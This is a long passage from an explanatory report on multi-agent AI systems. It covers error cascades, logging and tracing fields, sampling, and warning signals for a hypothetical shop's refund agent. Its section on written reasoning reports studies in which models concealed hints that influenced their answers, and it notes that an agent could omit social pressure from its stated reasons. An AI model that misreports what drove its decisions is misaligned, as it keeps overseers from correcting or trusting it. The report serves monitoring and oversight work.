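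The defence also depends on a correct record. The researchers built a knowledge base for their tests, and the shop would have to maintain one. If the record still contained the 30-day limit, the defence would send back every message with the correct 14-day limit.

### Do later agents correct mistakes?

Agents don't always amplify errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. They split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

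In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. Between one agent and the next, 54.6% of the claims the researchers tracked became weaker or correct, while 7.3% became worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or were overcorrected, which includes removing true statements. This helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though there were fewer unsupported claims.

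It isn't clear that the longer chain caused the improvement. The study's average scores for each model match its averages for each position to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The last answers may have scored better simply because Llama 3 wrote them. Still, rewriting seems to help somewhat, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, against 0.418 for a model that answered once (lower is better).

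Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic and report that later agents correct "only a small fraction of upstream errors". They cite *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), which tested chains of three agents on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question with access to that answer, and a critic gave the final answer. The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations.

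Barrak gives repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and its role. These figures make sense only if they are shares of all the exam questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly, which makes the rates look very low. A better measure is the share of the planners' wrong answers that later agents corrected. The planners made 901 mistakes in 5,384 attempts, and about 690 final answers were wrong. The chain thus removed just under a quarter of the planners' mistakes, after subtracting the correct answers that later agents spoiled. The share was about 40% on exam questions but only about 10% on logic puzzles.

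Agents correct mistakes more often than Reid and colleagues suggest, but about three-quarters of the initial mistakes still went uncorrected. The models tested were also older and answered questions with one right option, so the shop shouldn't expect the same rate.

Whether the later agent accepts an error probably depends largely on whether it has its own way of finding the truth. A model that knows about photosynthesis from its training can correct another agent's account of it. The refund agent can't know the shop's current refund limit from training. Unless it looks up the policy itself, it has little reason to reject what the policy agent reports.

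### Conditions that favour a cascade

Reid and colleagues identify three main conditions that make cascades more likely. The first is that agents exchange free text, which gives an error more ways to pass as valid. The second is that agents share a model and therefore its blind spots. The third is that nobody checks the final result against the original task, so the whole can be wrong even when each agent handles its own part correctly. Reid and colleagues add that models trained to be agreeable tend to defer to other agents, which strengthens a mistaken majority during a discussion.

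The evidence for using different models is mixed. The previous section showed how often models share errors, and AI Village already had agents from several companies when the imaginary list spread.

To deal with free text, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields. The shop would have to choose the fields carefully, because a form that had a field only for the refund limit would accept "30 days" as readily as "14 days". If the form also included the date of the policy page, an ordinary program could reject an outdated page.

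Barrak's results offer limited support for structured handoffs. On programming questions, a chain of three Claude agents was right 61% of the time with simple handoffs and 98% with structured ones. But Claude's first answers in the structured chains were already right 96% of the time, before any handoff. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, perhaps the wording of the prompt. On the logic puzzles, structured handoffs changed accuracy by less than four percentage points in most combinations.

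### Predicting the spread from each agent

The model by Xie and colleagues uses one *β* for every agent, although some agents are surely more careful than others. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that estimates how strongly each agent passes errors on. REPA compares two runs of a task that are identical except for an error planted in one of them. A separate model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the runs, and REPA bases its estimates on these scores.

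It then multiplies these strengths along each route to the final answer and adds the results. Suppose the refund agent passes on 80% of a change in its input and the records agent passes on 50%. A change in the policy agent's report would reach the customer's file at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40% of its original size. If the records agent also read the report directly, that route would add another 50%. The real calculation tracks four kinds of error, because one kind can turn into another along the way.

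If agents talk in a loop for three rounds, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so every route ends. REPA therefore also works for one-way chains, where the growth condition fails.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents with three models from the Qwen family. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to an error, and compared this ranking with REPA's prediction. The average correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method that predicted the final change from the initial one, ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

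REPA predicted the size of the change much less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly lower than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The shop could use REPA to decide which of two designs is more vulnerable, but not to forecast the number of wrong refunds.

REPA may also help find the source of a problem. When one agent fails, the agents after it often look faulty too. In a test where the researchers disabled the first agent, REPA located the source 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that only compared how much each agent's own work had changed.

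In these experiments, shared faults lowered accuracy more than cascades did. A factual error in the input that all agents received reduced it by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six arrangements. The same kind of error given to only one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points. At least in these tests, the other agents largely contained a mistake that started with one agent, so checking the shop's policy file should probably come before checking every message between agents.

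### When every agent does its job

Agents can also fail together in a feedback loop, where each agent responds to changes the others have made. Checking each agent's work separately may find no mistake.

Suppose the shop has 120 customers waiting in queue A and 80 in queue B. Each queue has its own agent, and both agents aim to keep the queues equal. Agent A sees that its queue is too long and moves 20 customers to B. At the same moment, agent B sees that its queue is too short and takes 20 customers from A. Either move alone would have balanced the queues, but together they leave 80 customers in A and 120 in B. At the next check the agents move 40 customers back, and if this repeats, some customers could keep changing queues without ever reaching the front.

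Adding a third agent makes the imbalance grow. If all three move half the difference, the queues go from 120 and 80 to 60 and 140, then to 180 and 20. If *k* agents act at once, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − *k*. One agent removes the difference, two reverse it at every step without shrinking it, and three reverse and double it until a queue runs out of customers. As with *βρ*(*A*), the outcome depends on the factor by which each round multiplies the last, but here no agent has passed on a false statement.

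SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion article by a Cisco executive, describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A database slows down at night. One agent doubles its capacity, a second sees unused capacity and starts removing it to save money, and a third sends more traffic to the database. Two minutes later the database is down. The article compares this case with real outages in 2025 that involved ordinary automated systems. At Cloudflare, for instance, a change in permissions led one program to produce a valid but unusually large file, and another program correctly enforced its size limit by rejecting the file.

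Checking each agent's messages for false claims wouldn't prevent the queue problem, because both agents reported the numbers accurately. The shop could put one agent in charge of both queues, or make each agent wait until the other's last move shows up in the figures, but someone would first have to notice the loop. Reid and colleagues point out that when harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, there may be no decisive step to find. An engineer who read only one agent's log would see a series of sensible decisions. They would have to line up both logs by time to see the customers going back and forth.

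## What must be recorded to see an agent's decisions

An engineer can find the loop between the two queue agents only if their logs contain the right details. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) count the steps leading to an agent's final output as part of its behaviour, including the tools it calls, the data it reads, the work it passes to other agents and its requests for human oversight. A good record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct those steps.

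### The fields of a useful record

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) publishes a short list of what a team should record from the first day. The table extends that list with memory and the identifiers of outside effects.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run ID and parent ID | Which run does this step belong to, and what started it? |
| Versions of the agent, model, prompt and tools | What exactly was running? |
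| Documents retrieved, with version or date | What information did the agent have? |
| Memory read and written | What came from earlier runs, and what did this run leave for later ones? |
| Tool arguments and results | What did the agent ask for, and what came back? |
| Approvals | Who, or which rule, allowed the action? |
| Identifier of each outside effect | What changed, and how can someone find it and undo it? |

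A few hundred refund agents may be working at once, so their log lines arrive mixed together. Every step in a run has the same run ID, which software can use to separate the runs. Each step also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that started it. Software can use these to arrange the run as a tree, with the customer's request at the top and the model calls and tool calls beneath it.

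The model's version should be recorded because a company often requests a model by a general name and gets whichever version the provider is running that day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has one field for the requested model and another for the model that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. A company that recorded only the requested name would not see when the provider switched versions. Tool versions should be recorded too. AAIF mentions agents that worked from a saved list of tools after the real list had changed.

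For retrieved data, AAIF recommends a "context receipt", a compact list of what went into the model's context. It includes the search query, the documents found and their versions, whether they came from a saved copy, and which of them reached the prompt. An agent might fetch the refund policy but no longer have it when it makes the decision. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that many agent programs keep only the most recent part of a long context, which can drop important early instructions.

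Memory records should include the ID of the run that wrote each entry. Someone could then trace the dozens of customer files in the previous section back to the same outdated page.

What a tool call returns matters as much as whether it succeeded. Sentry's *Debugging multi-agent AI*, an article from a company that sells monitoring software, describes a test system in which one agent argued for a proposal, a second argued against it and a third weighed the arguments. The third kept favouring one side, although every step had the status "ok". The developer read the tool results and found that the third agent preferred that side because its argument was better sourced. That side's searches had returned three or four solid facts each, while the other's had returned a single generic result.

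The shop holds refunds above $100 for an employee's approval. The record should show who approved each one, when, and what that person could see. If the screen showed only the amount and the words "within the limit", the approval is weak evidence that the employee checked the delivery date.

AAIF's list includes a flag for tool calls that have side effects, but the flag alone isn't enough to reverse a payment. The shop also needs the payment system's number for the refund, the ID of the confirmation message and the ID of any note in the customer's file. CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, advises keeping an audit record of tool calls in which programs can add entries but not change old ones.

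### One wrong refund, step by step

Suppose the shop's new 14-day limit took effect on 1 September as version 7 of its refund policy. On 23 September a customer asks for a refund on a lamp that arrived 20 days earlier, and the agent grants it. A full trace might contain the following.

| Step | Contents |
|---|---|
| Run starts | Run 7041, 23 September, 14:02; agent version 12, prompt version 8, model requested and model that answered |
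| Order lookup | Order 5512: lamp, $80, delivered 3 September |
| Policy lookup | Refund policy, version 6, 30-day limit, read from a saved copy |
| Model call | Decision to grant; stated reason "within the 30-day limit" |
| Identity check | Passed |
| Payment | $80 to the customer's card, payment 3380; below $100, so no approval needed |
| Confirmation | Message 9127 sent to the customer |

Weeks later, an accountant questions payment 3380. A search for that number brings up run 7041. The delivery date shows that the refund broke the new limit, and the policy lookup shows that this happened because the agent read version 6 three weeks after version 7 had replaced it. The model correctly applied the policy it had, so the shop should refresh the saved copy and leave the prompt alone. The shop can use the same fields to find the other mistakes, which are all payments since 1 September from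 runs that read version 6, where the item had arrived more than 14 days before the request.

Suppose the trace had recorded only that the policy lookup succeeded, without the version or the text. At least three explanations would fit: the agent read the old policy, it read the new one and misapplied it, or it received an empty page and assumed 30 days, a common limit in shops. The agent's stated reason wouldn't show which was true, because it could have written the same words in all three cases. Opening the policy file now wouldn't help either, since a routine refresh may have overwritten the saved copy. Nobody could determine which version the agent had read, and the shop could spend weeks rewriting the agent's prompt even though the agent had followed its instructions.

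If the payment number were missing instead, the shop would still find the outdated policy, but correcting the refunds would be harder. It would have to match refunds to runs by amount and time, which becomes guesswork when several customers get $80 back within a few minutes.

A version number is also useless if the shop deletes old versions, because then no one can open version 6 and read the "30 days" that explains the refund.

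### Following a trace from one agent to another

If the policy, refund and records agents from the previous section each start their own trace, the shop has three unconnected traces, and the outdated page appears in only one of them.

To connect them, the refund agent includes in its request to the policy agent the trace ID, which stays the same throughout, and the ID of the step making the request. The policy agent puts the trace ID on its own steps and records the requesting step's ID as their parent. Monitoring software can then place the policy lookup under the request that led to it, even if the agents run on different machines.

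A web standard, W3C Trace Context, specifies how to write these numbers. A2A, a protocol for connecting agents, recommends sending them in ordinary web headers. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that lets an agent return a structured list of its tool calls and its calls to other agents. The caller can nest this list inside its own trace, but the trace will lack the steps of any agent further down that doesn't support the extension.

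Calls to tools need the same link. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, fixed the names of the trace fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A trace can now follow a call from the agent's program to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls next. Several programs already did this informally, but a trace would have broken at any program that used different names.

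The web standards also provide a field, "baggage", for extra information that travels with the trace. A group working on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, has proposed using it for the ID of the user who delegated authority to the agent. That would help the shop find out whom a distant agent acted for. However, AAIF warns that baggage travels further than people expect and recommends limiting it to harmless details, such as the type of account. A customer's email address could end up in the logs of a company the customer has never heard of. An internal number that means nothing outside the shop would probably be safe enough.

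Even a well-connected trace needs to include the message that passed between the agents. Sentry warns that mistakes in a handoff look like mistakes by the agent that received it. If the policy agent reports "30 days" without the date of the page, and the trace doesn't include that report, the refund agent appears to have invented the limit. AAIF also recommends recording whether the second agent inherited the first agent's permissions, and whether the first agent checked what the second returned.

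### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If two teams record the same kind of model call under different names, a search for one name misses the other team's data. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI are a common vocabulary meant to prevent this. The operation name is "invoke_agent" for an agent run, usually "chat" for a model call, and "execute_tool" for a tool call. Standard fields hold the agent's version, the model, the conversation, the data source and the number of tokens.

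For an agent's run, OpenTelemetry unconditionally requires only the type of operation and the model provider. Other fields either apply when the information is available or are only recommended, and a trace omits the text of instructions and messages unless the company chooses to include it. The data-source field can identify the shop's policy database, but not which version of the policy it returned. A trace could therefore follow the conventions perfectly and still lack the policy version, the one field that explains run 7041, unless the shop added it.

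OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Their official status is "Development", so names can still change. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found no official release in the new repository as of 21 August, and Datadog's monthly summaries through October mention none.

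Some of OpenTelemetry's names have already changed. According to the database company Greptime (2026), one version replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and a later one required the name of each tool-call span to include the tool's name. Companies also use names that OpenTelemetry doesn't define. Sentry's *AI agent observability* labels model calls "request" in its examples, which isn't one of OpenTelemetry's predefined operations.

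A chart that searches for an old name will be empty. OpenTelemetry (2026) warned that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. The shop can tell which happened by comparing the number of payments in its traces with the number in the payment system.

Using the conventions still seems better than inventing private names. AAIF notes that the main monitoring products already read them, and converting from a known older version is easier than converting from a vocabulary that only one team understands. But adopting them takes work. In November, OpenTelemetry said that each new agent framework requires finding where to attach the recording, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it.

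### Why counts and traces do different jobs

CNCF advises using metrics for alerts and traces for finding causes. A metric covers every run, takes little storage and is quick to compare with last week's. A trace can show why the agent granted payment 3380, which a metric can't, but nobody can watch 20,000 traces a day for a change in the total.

Metrics have labels, which divide a total into smaller groups. If the shop labels its count of tool calls by five tools, two outcomes and three agent versions, the metrics server keeps 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 separate series of numbers. Each series gains a new value every minute or so and can reveal a trend.

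Adding the run ID as a label would stop these metrics from showing trends. With 20,000 runs a day and five tool calls in each, the server would create 100,000 new series every day, each recording a single event. CNCF warns that unique identifiers in labels can crash the metrics server. According to Datadog, OpenTelemetry's metrics group published a guide to setting limits in August 2026. Run IDs, payment numbers and customer numbers belong in traces and logs, where someone can search for them.

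The policy version makes a good label because only a few versions exist. A count of refunds by policy version would have shown version 6 still in use on 2 September. An engineer could then have opened the trace of any of those refunds to find the saved copy.

### What the agent writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not match what drove the answer. The words "within the 30-day limit" in the trace of run 7041 are therefore better treated as another output of the model than as an explanation of its decision.

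Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

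*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. It distinguished each model's reasoning from its answer, which is normally all a customer sees.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| In both (the remainder) | 32.3% |

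The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the visible answer in only about 33%. A shop that saved the agent's messages to customers but not its reasoning would lose most of those mentions. With some models and some types of hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer left it out in more than 90% of cases.

The studies that reported 25–39% and 88% used different models, and their results also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement, so the difference can't be read as a year's progress. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored reasoning with two automatic methods. One rated 69.7% of it faithful overall and the other 82.6%. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

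*Lie to Me* also found that models were less likely to acknowledge social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. If an angry message persuades the refund agent to make an exception, the agent may well give a reason that doesn't mention the anger. But exam questions with planted hints are very different from refund requests, so the paper's percentages shouldn't be applied to refund agents.

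The shop may not have the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 return only summaries of their reasoning, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Summarizing adds another step at which information can be lost.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning and, for agents, on to action and then monitoring. Each link has its own limits. For example, an agent could reason correctly about an $80 refund but send the payment system a request for $800, and faithful reasoning would not prevent that error.

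Written reasoning is still worth saving. An engineer who reads "within the 30-day limit" knows immediately to check the policy lookup, and a stated intention to skip the identity check is a good reason to stop a run. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the run is sound, because a model can leave out what influenced it. The tool calls and their results are the records to check for whether the agent verified the customer's identity, which policy it read and how much it paid. AAIF similarly advises producing the summary of a run from its trace and event log instead of asking the agent what it did.

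### Records held by different companies

The shop, the model provider and the payment company each hold part of the record of run 7041. The shop has the policy lookup, the provider may have the full reasoning, and the payment company knows whether the money arrived. Rao and colleagues found that developers, hosts and providers generally have only partial information about a system in use. One participant in the NIST workshops said "we just don't have visibility" into what outside applications do with an organisation's data.

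Asking for the missing records may not work. Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles: activity logs can contain personal data that a company is not allowed to share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing. Some use leaves no company record because employees use AI services through their personal accounts.

Collecting logs from many separate machines is difficult even within one organisation. Messages take time to travel, so no one can capture the state of every agent at the same instant. If the two queue agents' clocks differed by a few seconds, one agent could appear to have responded to the other when both had acted at once.

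The shop can reduce its dependence on other companies by saving everything it sends and receives. OpenTelemetry has a field for the ID that the provider gives each model response. The shop can save this ID and quote it if it later asks the provider to investigate.

### Personal data and storage

A refund trace can contain a name, an address, a photograph of someone's living room and anything else the customer wrote. AAIF recommends removing sensitive data as early as possible, ideally before it leaves the company's own systems. But removing too much can hide the agent's mistakes. AAIF's own sample of a tool call blanks out all the arguments and keeps only a summary of the result, so a record like this wouldn't show that the agent had looked up order 5521 instead of 5512. The shop could remove the customer's name and card number but keep the order number.

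A record without names can still identify a user. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help someone do this. For example, anyone who can also see a shop's payments might be able to identify a customer from a record of an $80 refund for a lamp at 14:02 on 23 September. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, which no method of redaction removes entirely.

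The context receipt makes the trade-off easier because it contains references instead of text. The policy's version number was enough to explain run 7041. But to investigate a misjudged photograph, someone would have to look at it, so the shop would have to keep the photograph for as long as it might want to investigate. Wang recommends deciding in advance which systems may save full text, how long to keep it and who can open it.

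Saving every model input in full is cheap for the refund agent. Suppose each run has six model calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The model receives the whole conversation again at every call, so the saved inputs total 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 6,000 = 21,000 tokens per run, although only 6,000 are new. At about four characters per token, 20,000 runs a day take up about 1.7 gigabytes.

On a longer task, with 100 calls instead of six, the same method stores about 50 times as much text as necessary, and AAIF notes that a single run can already reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Saving only what is new at each step avoids the repetition. Participants in the NIST workshops still named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, particularly for long agent tasks, and some organisations may avoid monitoring because of it.

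### Which runs to keep

Full logging keeps everything the system records about every run, but it creates the largest store of personal data, and no one will ever read most of the logs.

Random sampling keeps a fixed share of runs, chosen without regard to what happened in them. It gives a fair picture of ordinary work. If the shop keeps one run in 100 and reviews all 200 each day, it can estimate its usual error rate without bias. The weakness is rare faults. If a fault occurs in *k* runs and the shop keeps each run with probability *p*, the chance of keeping at least one faulty run is:

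1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Faulty runs | Keeping 1 in 1,000 | Keeping 1 in 100 | Keeping 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 400 (one day of the outdated policy) | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 5,600 (14 days) | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a fault occurs ten times, a sample of 1 in 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one of the ten, the shop would need to save about a quarter of all runs. A reviewer would also have to notice the fault in the saved runs. After 14 days at 1 in 1,000, the shop would have about six wrong refunds among 280 saved runs, and the reviewer would have to compare the dates to spot them.

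The alternative is to keep only unusual runs, such as those with errors, repeated tool calls or high costs. This works well for an agent stuck in a loop, but it would discard run 7041, which had no errors, the usual five tool calls and a normal cost. It also leaves the shop without ordinary runs for comparison, and an error rate calculated from the saved runs would be far too high.

If the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, it can't base that decision on how the run ends. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for sampling at that point: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them separates a good refund from a bad one. Deciding at the end solves this, but the system has to hold every trace until the run finishes. If another company discards its part in the meantime, the trace will be incomplete.

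AAIF sensibly suggests saving the compact details of every run, and the full text only for a sample, for failures and while someone is investigating a problem. It also lists runs with outside effects for human review. The shop makes far too many payments to review each one, but it could keep the full traces of all runs with outside effects, including run 7041.

With compact details for all 20,000 runs, the shop could find every refund made under version 6, even if there were only ten, without reading any conversations. A fault that appears only in the text would be harder to find. If the agent wrongly promised ten customers a discount on their next order, and those runs ended without a payment or an error, a random sample of 1 in 100 runs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those conversations.

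## Signals that give early warning

Nobody at the shop can read the records of 20,000 runs a day, so the staff need a way to know when to look. A signal is a number calculated from the records, such as the average number of steps in a run, that people or software watch for changes. Leading signals change before anyone feels the harm, while late signals, such as complaints, change because the harm has already happened. Both kinds can also change when nothing is wrong.

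| Signal | Fault it can catch | Innocent change that also moves it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | An agent that is stuck or lost | Harder requests | Evidence that points both ways |
| Repeated identical tool calls | A loop | Repeated checks on a slow system | Production data and experiments |
| Tool errors | A broken tool, or an agent that misuses it | A brief outage that a retry gets past | Production data and experiments |
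| Cost per run | Loops and overlong contexts | A new model or longer messages from customers | Experiments for the link with failure, only advice for the alarm |
| Mix of actions | Misleading tool results or a bad instruction | A sale or a new product | Small experiments and advice |
| Hand-overs to people | Cases the agent can't handle | A lower limit for approvals | Mostly advice |
| Complaints (late) | Errors that hurt customers | A courier's delays | Incident data |
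| Reversals (late) | Decisions that staff or banks overturn | Exceptions made out of goodwill | A direct record of corrections |
| Losses (late) | Errors that cost the shop money | More legitimate refunds after a sale | A direct record of harm |

### Loops and tool errors

The best evidence concerns agents that get stuck. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify about 43,000 runs of coding agents at Meta, and found loops in 5.2% of runs and repeated tool-call failures in 14.0%. One sign of a loop was three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row.

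Switching models can also change these numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 looped more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.6% of runs against 2.2%) but failed to follow instructions less often (13.2% against 18.7%). A switch from Sonnet to Opus might therefore have set off a company's loop alarm even though the agent had arguably improved.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tested whether simple measures, such as repeated actions, loops and errors, can predict failure while a run is still going. They collected 2,183 runs by agents that used websites. For each run, they fed 31 of these measures into a statistical model that updated its estimate of the risk at every step. In one run, the agent had to set a due date in January 2030. The estimated risk crossed the alarm threshold at step 8, when the agent clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list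 of years. The agent then clicked the same button again, later spent fourteen steps going round the same three parts of the page, and hit the 30-step limit without finishing.

Most failures were harder to catch. When Pan and colleagues let the alarm stop 5% of good runs by mistake, these measures caught 19% of the failing runs. When they let it stop 20%, the measures caught 43%. The estimates were also less accurate early in a run, when a warning would be most useful.

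At the shop, 600 of the day's 20,000 decisions are wrong after the policy change. An alarm that flagged 19% of wrong runs and 5% of good ones would flag 114 wrong runs and 970 good ones, so only about one flagged run in ten would contain a mistake. Checking flagged runs would still find mistakes more often than checking a random sample, in which about one run in 33 would be wrong.

Failing runs can also be unusually short. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents on unreliable tools and found that in 48.6% of failed runs, the agent made heavy use of tools after an error but did not recover. In another 26.7%, the agent gave up early or returned an invalid answer. An alarm for too many tool calls would miss this second group. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) predicted many later failures from the first tool call alone, using clues such as how many words the question and the result shared.

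In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained lightweight monitors only on healthy runs, then tested them on nine sets of runs by real agents, mostly with faults introduced on purpose. Detection depended heavily on the type of fault. The main monitor caught 48–100% of loops, depending on the set, and 17–100% of cases where tool errors piled up, but at most 20% of cases where the fault was a wrong document. The shop's outdated policy is much more like a wrong document than a loop.

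### Length and cost

For any one agent, longer runs are a warning sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But harder tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds. Among different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6).

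Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that nobody should use run length alone to detect failures. The shop's average run length could rise because the agent is lost, because customers are sending harder cases, or because a new version is checking its work more carefully. Comparing runs of the same type, such as refunds for damaged lamps, would remove some of this ambiguity.

CNCF advises an alert when one run costs more than some multiple of the agent's recent average, and says that sudden jumps almost always indicate a bug, but it offers no data for this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which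 supports CNCF's link between cost and loops. But because token use varies so much even on the same task, an alarm set close to the average would go off constantly.

A change meant to save money can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a case where removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

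### The mix of actions and hand-overs

The mix of actions is the share of each kind of step an agent takes, such as lookups, payments and refusals. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) found that this mix can reveal problems that other signals miss. One kind of inconsistent tool response barely changed the probabilities the model assigned to text, but could still change which tool the agent was most likely to use next. It often pushed the agent towards tools that change data, and in eight of nine such cases towards the same tool.

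The mix of steps may also be steadier than the length of a run. The coding agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined most closely divided their steps between reading, editing and testing in similar proportions on simple and complex tasks. If the shop's agent is similar, harder requests would make its runs longer without changing the mix much, so a shift in the mix would be more suspicious than a longer run.

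The case for monitoring hand-overs rests mainly on advice. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a slowly rising hand-over rate among the changes to watch for. The closest evidence comes from a 15-day test by Nanda and colleagues, in which half of the agents received automatic guidance when they misbehaved. Engineers had to step in 4.2% less often with those agents. This suggests that human involvement increases with misbehaviour, but the effect is small, and the test measured how often engineers stepped in, not how often agents asked for help. A falling hand-over rate also deserves attention, because an agent that has become overconfident will hand over fewer cases.

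### A fault that moves none of these signals

None of the six leading signals would change if the shop's agent kept using the old refund policy, because the agent would be doing exactly what it did the week before.

The new policy should produce 400 more refusals a day, so if the shop normally refuses 2,000, the count should rise to about 2,400 on the first day. A count still near 2,000 would be a warning, because it would show that the agent hadn't picked up the new rule. This check requires someone to write down the expected effect of a policy change before making it.

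### What late signals are good for

Complaints, reversals and losses arrive late, but they are much closer to what the shop cares about. The shop can also use them to check which leading signals work. If the runs behind last month's reversed refunds had no more repeated calls than other runs, the loop alarm isn't catching the mistakes that lead to reversals.

Companies still depend heavily on people to report faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users were often the first to notice problems such as invalid answers. Of the incidents the monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms.

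These services supplied models and were not agents, and nearly half were still in development or preview. Their monitoring has presumably improved since then. The figures still show what happens when a company adapts monitors designed for crashes and delays to a system that can fail by giving a bad answer.

### Baselines and slow drift

A signal means little without a baseline, which is its normal range before the change the shop wants to detect. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. The shop would want to include weekends and would need to avoid treating activity during a big sale as normal.

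A baseline from one agent may be useless for another. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and applied it to another doing the same tasks with the same tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs no better than chance. After recalibration on the second model's runs, it gave a failing run a higher score than a healthy one about 88% of the time. A change of model therefore requires a new baseline, which the operator has to collect just when a fault is most likely. A staged rollout helps because the customers still using the old version provide a comparison.

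The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold. One of the Microsoft monitors raised an incident if more than 4% of calls failed within 60 minutes. This works for sudden breakdowns but can miss drift, a gradual change in which no single day looks unusual. Suppose the refund agent hands 5% of its cases to people, and this rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week. An alarm set at 10% would not go off for almost a year, and by then the support team's work would have doubled.

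AWS suggests updating the baseline every week for an agent that is still changing and every month or less often for a stable one. This prevents false alarms when normal behaviour changes for good reasons, but it can hide the drift. Each week adds only about 20 hand-overs to a daily total of 1,000, so every week looks much like the one before. The shop could keep a recent baseline to catch sudden changes and an old one from a period when people had checked the agent's work.

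Even an old baseline fails if performance was already declining when it was set. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this in long conversations. Performance fell from the first turn, before the period the researchers had chosen as normal, so the monitors' baseline included the decline.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A threshold on hourly or daily totals treats each period separately, so several slightly bad days in a row may never trigger it. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up deviations from the expected level across periods. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this family of tests for monitoring language models.

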